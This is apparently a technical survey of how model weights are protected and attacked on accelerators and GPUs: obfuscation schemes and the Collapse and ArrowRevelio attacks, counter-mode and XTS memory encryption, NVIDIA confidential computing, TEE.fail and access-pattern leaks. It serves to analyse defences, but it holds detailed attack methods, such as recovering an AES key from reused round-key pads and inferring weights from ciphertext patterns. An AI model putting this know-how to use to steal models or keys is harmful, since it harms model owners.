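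Zhou, Almalky and colleagues' evidence that EIM-TRNG protects against theft was that retraining the altered network gave no better results than training a new one. The schemes that Collapse examined easily pass this test, since the column for training from the altered weights shows worse results than starting from the base model. All of them still failed once the attacker undid the alterations before training, so a retraining test can't show that a scheme has hidden the weights.

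Changing the secret more often can weaken the protection, because it gives Collapse more versions to compare. Never changing it isn't safe either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a repair that mixes the columns. In their tests, each stored column was a combination of two original columns, so it no longer pointed in the direction of either. The scheme mixes the rows in a similar way, and the TEE mixes the input to match, so that the GPU's result can still be corrected with little computation. A block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with this scheme, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

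Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, about the same as an attacker could get from the base model alone. For the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, however, the copy reached 66.9 per cent, while training from the base model gave 51.2. The altered weights may still have helped the attacker there, but the difference could also be chance.

The more serious problem is that Zhou, Li and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed to stop, but another attack broke it about a year later.

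Mixing only the columns would probably not be enough. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs of columns, so an attacker who had removed the masks could test every pair in the base model against each stored column. Mixing the rows too prevents this simple test. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the full scheme yet.

### Models with no public base

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all depend on a public base model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports that ArrowRevelio matched every column correctly when it used the GPT-2 checkpoint that the owner had fine-tuned. When it used an independently trained GPT-2 model, with the same architecture but unrelated weights, it matched 0.09 per cent of columns, and the recovered model was right 51.8 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, which is close to chance.

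An owner who trains a model from scratch and never releases a related one would therefore be much safer from these attacks. An owner who starts from a public model wouldn't be protected by hiding which one, because the attacker can try the likely candidates. ArrowRevelio scored each candidate by how clearly its columns matched the stored ones. The right checkpoint scored 0.80 and the independent one 0.01. An attacker could also use a leaked earlier version of a private model to attack later versions.

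Some of the protection would fail even if the attacker had no base model, because the stages of Collapse that line up the versions and remove the low-rank masks don't use one. The attacker would still have to work out the order and scales of the columns from how neighbouring layers fit together. Zhou, Li and colleagues didn't test this. Attackers who can choose the inputs can also use the attacks on precomputed noise and on shuffled activations, which work on models that share nothing with a public one.

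## What does memory encryption hide, and what still leaks?

An attacker can undo shuffling and masking piece by piece, checking each piece along the way. Memory encryption prevents this with a real cipher, usually AES. A circuit at the edge of the processor encrypts what the processor writes to DRAM and decrypts what it reads back, using a key that never leaves the chip, so a copy of DRAM contains only ciphertext. The attacker can still see where the data is, when it changes, and whether the same ciphertext appears twice.

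### Counter mode

AES turns one 16-byte block into another. Designers of AI accelerators mostly use it in counter mode, where the data itself doesn't go through AES. The chip encrypts the block's address together with a version number, which increases each time the processor writes to that address. The result is a random-looking string called a pad, or keystream. The chip XORs the pad with the data P to get the ciphertext C:

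C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, version),

where K is the key. If a byte of a weight is 00101101 and the pad byte is 10110110, DRAM holds 10011011. XORing that with the same pad byte gives the weight back.

Counter mode is fast because the chip knows the address before the data arrives. It can calculate the pad while it waits for DRAM, and then it only has to XOR the pad with the data.

The main overhead comes from the version numbers. The chip must never use the same pad for two different pieces of data, so it has to track every block that changes. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan et al., 2026) simulates an Intel-style design with a 7-byte version number for each 64-byte block. For 16 GB of data, the version numbers take up 1.75 GB, far too much to keep on the chip. But weights don't change while the model runs, so one version number can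 cover the whole model.

The owner still has to be careful when replacing the model. Suppose the chip stores model W₁ and later W₂ at the same addresses, with the same key and version number. An attacker who saved both ciphertexts can XOR them, and the pads cancel:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = W₁ ⊕ W₂.

If W₁ was a public base model, the attacker now has every bit of W₂. A new random key at each start, or a new version number for each model, prevents this.

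### AES-XTS

Server CPUs have a different problem, since they have to encrypt any program's data, most of which changes often. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, confidential computing on a CPU protects the calculations inside the processor package and encrypts the data in system memory. Intel and AMD do this with AES-XTS or close relatives of it, which need no version numbers. The chip uses a second key to turn the address into a secret value T, called a tweak, and mixes it in before and after encryption:

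C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

XTS encrypts the same data differently at different addresses, so a block of zeros doesn't stand out as it would in electronic codebook mode, the simplest way of using AES. But XTS is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

This hardly matters for weights. The processor writes them once, so each address only ever has one ciphertext, and an attacker learns no more about them from a thousand snapshots than from one. There is a small leak if the owner updates the model without changing the key, because unchanged blocks keep their ciphertext and the attacker can see which layers the owner retrained. That doesn't reveal any weights unless the attacker already knows the old ones, in which case they also know the unchanged part of the new model.

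XTS is a little slower to read than counter mode because the chip can't start decrypting until the data arrives.

### Why memory scramblers failed

Memory controllers were XORing data with pseudo-random patterns long before they encrypted it. This scrambling breaks up long runs of identical bits, which cause electrical noise on the memory wires. Scrambled memory looks random, so it is easy to mistake scrambling for encryption.

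Suppose a scrambler has 4,096 patterns of 64 bytes each and chooses between them by address. A 16 GB memory has 250 million 64-byte blocks, so each pattern covers about 61,000 of them. Memory usually contains many blocks of zeros, and XORing a pattern with zeros gives the pattern, so an attacker only has to look for 64-byte values that appear unusually often. Once the attacker has the full set of patterns, which takes up 256 KB, they can unscramble everything, including weights that contain no zeros.

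An accelerator can make the same mistake with AES by using one 16-byte pad for all four parts of a 64-byte block. The reuse is tempting because one AES engine produces only 16 bytes of pad at a time, which is too slow for most accelerators. The SeDA paper (Xuan et al.) describes how an attacker can exploit it. The attacker finds the most common 16-byte value in the encrypted block and guesses that it stands for zeros. If the guess is right, that value is the pad, and it also decrypts the other parts.

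SeDA XORs the shared pad with a different AES round key for each 16-byte part of a block. Xuan and colleagues consider this secure because each part then has its own pad. However, the pads within a block are closely related. If two neighbouring parts are all zeros, their ciphertexts are the shared pad XORed with two round keys, k₁ and k₂. XORing the ciphertexts removes the shared pad and leaves k₁ ⊕ k₂.

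That is enough to recover the key, at least if the chip uses the round keys in order. The AES-128 key schedule uses the rule wᵢ = wᵢ₋₄ ⊕ wᵢ₋₁, so the XOR of two neighbouring round keys contains three of the four words of the later one. Undoing a fixed scrambling step gives the fourth. Anyone with one round key can run the schedule backwards to the original key, so a single run of 32 zero bytes could expose the whole model.

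The 2026 design by Xuan, Xuan and colleagues instead chooses from up to 1,024 combinations of round keys, which makes the last step harder. But two pads in the same block still differ only by a combination of round keys. Their security argument, that a random-looking pad stays random-looking after an XOR with a fixed unknown value, applies only to each pad on its own. Running AES separately for every 16 bytes avoids the problem but needs more hardware.

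### What encryption costs an accelerator

Zuo and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA GTX 480, a gaming GPU from 2010, with an AES engine in each of its six memory controllers. The engines could handle 8 GB/s each, or 48 GB/s in total, while this kind of memory delivers more than 160 GB/s, so encryption became the bottleneck. The GPU executed 30 to 38 per cent fewer instructions per cycle on three image classifiers, and the time to process an input rose by 39 to 60 per cent. Counter mode did no better than encrypting the data directly, because the GPU had to fetch the counters too.

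Xuan, Xuan and colleagues got much lower figures by simulating chips with slower memory and enough AES hardware to keep up with it. Their server chip resembles Google's first TPU, and their edge chip resembles a Samsung phone processor. The table shows each type of protection's average slowdown over 13 networks. SGX is Intel's TEE for CPUs, and MGX is an accelerator design that computes the version numbers on the chip.

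| Type of protection | Security data stored in DRAM | Server chip | Edge chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX style, 64-byte blocks | Tags, version numbers and a tree of checks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| SGX style, 512-byte blocks | The same, for larger blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MGX style, 64-byte blocks | Tags | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX style, 512-byte blocks | Tags | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| The 2026 design | One tag per layer | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

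Nearly all of this overhead comes from detecting tampering. Tags show whether someone has changed the data, and the tree shows whether someone has put back an old version. An owner who is only worried about an attacker reading the weights could leave out both, and the remaining overhead would come mainly from the AES engines.

Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* that a chip's designers can plan the tags for weights in advance, because weights are read-only. Activations are harder to handle because the chip has to make new tags for them after every calculation. Their November 2026 design, Seculor, is on average 50.2 per cent faster than earlier encrypted designs, but this figure doesn't show how its speed compares with that of an unprotected chip.

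None of these simulations comes near the speed of a data-centre GPU. The simulated server chip reads 20 GB/s from memory, while Rubin's peak is 22 TB/s, 1,100 times as much. The fastest AES engine that Xuan, Xuan and colleagues list handles 16 bytes per clock cycle and uses 165 picojoules for each 16-byte block. At 1 GHz, Rubin would need

22 × 10¹² / (16 × 10⁹) = 1,375

of these engines. They would take up around 108 million logic gates, which is not much on such a large chip, but they would use about 227 watts at full speed. The engine figures are for older manufacturing processes, and a new GPU would need far less power. Even so, encrypting HBM at full speed would be a noticeable expense.

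### Encrypting only the important weights

SEAL, designed by Zuo and colleagues, saves time by encrypting only part of the model. It ranks the rows of weights in each layer by the sum of their absolute values and encrypts the top half. It also encrypts the activations that those rows multiply, since an attacker could otherwise solve for the weights. SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final layer of the model. The design ran 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as full encryption.

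Zuo and colleagues tested the security of partial encryption by giving an attacker 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and letting them query the victim model with another 40,000 that they generated from these. An attacker with no weights trained a copy that was about 75 per cent accurate, compared with 94 per cent for the original. With the top 20 per cent of each layer encrypted, the copy reached 80 per cent. When 40 per cent or more was encrypted, the exposed weights gave the attacker no measurable advantage.

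But this attacker could have made better use of what they had. They filled in the missing weights with random numbers and kept the exposed ones fixed during training. An attacker with a public base model would start the missing half from the base model's values. Zhang, Gong and colleagues found that designs that hide part of a model in a TEE offered little protection from such an attacker, and SEAL exposes half of most layers. Full encryption avoids having to guess which weights an attacker will find useful.

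### Do NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their HBM?

Hopper, launched in 2022, was NVIDIA's first GPU generation with a full confidential-computing mode, but it doesn't encrypt HBM. The H100's processor and 80 GB of HBM share a single package, and NVIDIA considers the wires between them out of reach of common tools such as interposers, which an attacker inserts between a memory module and its socket. The GPU computes on unencrypted data at the memory's full speed.

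Confidential mode protects the weights by controlling who can read the memory. A firewall blocks the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from the protected part of HBM, and ordinary programs can copy data out of it only through engines that must encrypt the data. An attacker who controls the host therefore gets ciphertext, but one who found a way to read HBM directly would get the weights.

NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external video memory in confidential mode. The card's DRAM chips are on the circuit board, where an interposer could reach them. NVIDIA makes no such statement about the Blackwell B200, which uses HBM, although the same notes describe its confidential mode.

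NVIDIA's white paper from the same month, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), is less clear. It describes AES encryption on all the paths into and out of the GPU, but doesn't describe any between the GPU and its HBM. However, a passage about availability mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that the GPU's memory is encrypted too. This is probably loose wording, since the paper also covers Hopper, where HBM holds plaintext.

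Other authors disagree about whether the B200 keeps weights encrypted in its HBM. Jain and colleagues state that the weights end up there as plaintext. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. But their list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the PCIe link, the channel for commands to the GPU, and the NVLink connections between GPUs. They measured performance and explicitly assumed the security held, so their paper isn't good evidence against Jain and colleagues.

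| GPU | Where the DRAM is | Does confidential mode encrypt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 | HBM, inside the package | No |
| Blackwell B200 | HBM, inside the package | Almost certainly not |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | On the circuit board | Yes, according to NVIDIA in August 2025 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | NVIDIA's descriptions don't say so |

Rubin's marketing is easy to misread as saying that its HBM is encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but Hopper also protects its memory, and does so without encrypting it. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every bus. Taken literally, that would include the bus between a GPU and its HBM, but the article mentions only connections between chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise describes encryption of data as it travels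 between GPUs and CPUs. As of December 2026, an owner should assume that HBM holds plaintext on all three generations.

Speed tests can't settle whether HBM is encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a Blackwell B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed in confidential mode. That is consistent with unencrypted HBM, but large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so a modest slowdown in memory would have little effect on their speed.

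Yin and Wang lost 13 to 27 per cent of throughput when serving language models, and traced the loss to the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU one piece of work in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. They cut the loss to between 1 and 3 per cent by bundling many pieces together and fixing the serving software. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reported losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent for a B300 system. Confidential mode also slows the copying of weights to the GPU, to about 10 GB/s, but copying a 16 GB model takes less than two seconds and usually happens only once.

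### Watching ciphertext change

Activations and program variables change all the time, unlike weights. With deterministic encryption, an attacker who watches the ciphertext at one address can tell when an old value returns.

Suppose a program signs a message with a 256-bit secret key. For each bit of the key in turn, it writes either all zeros or all ones to the same 16 bytes of memory. The attacker sees only two ciphertexts, A and B, in an order such as A, B, B, A. They don't know which one stands for zeros, but they have narrowed 2²⁵⁶ candidate keys to two without breaking AES. Making the program take the same time whatever the key is, as careful programmers do, doesn't prevent this attack.

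Nertney and Mandakolathur call this kind of leak unacceptable on the link between CPU and GPU, because an attacker could learn about the system if repeated messages produced repeated ciphertext. NVIDIA prevents this by changing an input to the cipher with every message. The CPUs on the other end of the link don't do the same for every write to DRAM, because they would have to store a version number for each block.

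*HyperTheft* (2024) used this leak to attack the weights of neural networks running inside a TEE. The information comes from data that the network keeps rewriting as it runs, because the weights' own ciphertext never changes and so reveals nothing. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron with weights w and input x outputs zero whenever w · x is negative. An attacker who recognises the ciphertext for zeros therefore learns something about w.

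Each observation reveals very little. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit activations and matches only if all eight are zero. If each is zero half the time, independently of the others, one block in 256 matches on average. Even a match gives the attacker at most one bit of information about each neuron, while a neuron with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each contains up to 65,536 bits, so recovering exact weights this way would take a very long recording.

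*HyperTheft* uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network, to turn the ciphertext patterns into weights that do the same job as the originals without matching their exact values, which is enough for most thieves. The attack should be harder against current language models, because most of them use smooth functions in place of ReLU and rarely produce exact zeros. Counter mode with a new version number for every write would stop the leak, because a repeated value would get a different ciphertext each time it was written.

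### TEE.fail and the attestation keys

An attacker who wants to see a variable change thousands of times a second has to record the memory bus, because a snapshot that takes 45 seconds would miss nearly all of the changes. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, recorded the bus with an interposer for DDR5, the current generation of server memory. The equipment cost under $1,000. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the attack takes three minutes and works against the latest TEEs, while two attacks from the month before, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only with the older DDR4.

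TEE.fail requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel as well as read DRAM. A cloud company that wanted to steal a customer's model would have both kinds of access.

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys rather than weights. A processor uses its attestation key to sign a statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running, which customers rely on to decide whether to trust the machine. In NVIDIA's recommended design for running private models on a customer's premises, the model arrives encrypted, and a separate service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking the attestation.

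An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a false statement that an ordinary machine is secure. If the service accepted the statement, it would send the attacker the model's key, which decrypts the entire model. The GPU has its own signing key, which NVIDIA builds into the chip and which never leaves it. But the CPU's statement is separate, so the attacker could combine a forged one with a genuine statement from a real GPU. TEE.fail therefore threatens the weights even if they were never in the memory that the attacker recorded.

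### How the chipmakers respond

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs are meant to withstand, so on their terms TEE.fail doesn't violate their security guarantees.

NVIDIA promises more than that in its own white paper. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" and list basic ones as covered. One of their goals is to stop interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. TEE.fail used a DDR memory interposer that costs less than $1,000, which is hard to call sophisticated. Encrypting the CPU's memory is Intel's and AMD's job, as NVIDIA could point out, but a customer who relies on the complete system gets no more protection than its weakest part provides.

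Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that keeps its own servers in a guarded building, but much less so for an owner who installs a private model on somebody else's premises, because the person with physical access there may be the most likely to steal it.

### Attacks that change memory

DDRop, from September 2026, is an active attack that interferes with memory, which an adversary who can only read DRAM can't do. It doesn't show that such an adversary can get past AES.

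Active attacks are a separate problem because encryption alone doesn't detect changes. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. Tags let the chip detect this, but an attacker can still replay an old block by copying it with its valid tag and putting both back later. To detect a replay, the chip needs a record of the current versions that the attacker can't alter. The version numbers and tree that made the SGX-style design so slow provide this record. Read-only weights take less work to protect because a single tag on the chip can cover the whole model, but the chip can detect a change only after reading all the weights.

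An owner who fears only theft might skip these checks. That is safe as long as the attacker can't write to memory. If they can, they may be able to make the processor reveal data the encryption was hiding.

### What access patterns reveal

Even perfect encryption leaves memory addresses visible to someone who listens on the memory bus. Suppose the listener sees a processor read 8 KB that it just wrote, read 33.6 MB that it never writes to, and then write 8 KB somewhere else. The 33.6 MB must be weights. With 16-bit numbers, 8 KB holds 4,096 values, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, which take up 33.6 MB, so the listener can work out the layer's size without decrypting anything.

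The same method works for image networks. If a convolutional layer turns 64 channels into 128 and has 73,728 weights, each pair of channels has

73,728 / (64 × 128) = 9

weights, so the layer uses 3 × 3 filters. Together with the order of the reads and writes, such sizes give the listener the whole architecture. Zuo and colleagues assumed that their attacker could do this, and designed SEAL to protect the weights anyway.

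*NeuroPlug* (2024) argues that adding dummy reads and writes doesn't work well as a defence, because an attacker can filter out the noise. If a layer reads 33.6 MB and the chip adds a random amount between 0 and 10 MB each time, the smallest total over many runs will be close to 33.6 MB. NeuroPlug also compresses the activations before adding noise. This multiplies the real traffic by a factor the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker has two unknowns to separate instead of one.

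Compression can leak information because the size of compressed data depends on its contents. A chip that compresses data by leaving out zeros writes less when more activations are zero. The number of zeros depends on the weights, so the amount of traffic reveals a little about them. NeuroPlug addresses this by rounding the sizes to a few standard ones.

NVIDIA's confidential mode also leaves some patterns visible. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the CPU encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU but not the data that describes the message queue. An attacker who can read the shared memory can therefore find the queue and follow its activity.

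These patterns could expose a valuable secret if the company has invented a new architecture. Most owners of a fine-tuned public model have no such secret to lose, because the architecture is already public. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the patterns also show which weights are used. That depends on the text being processed, so the model's users may have the most to lose.
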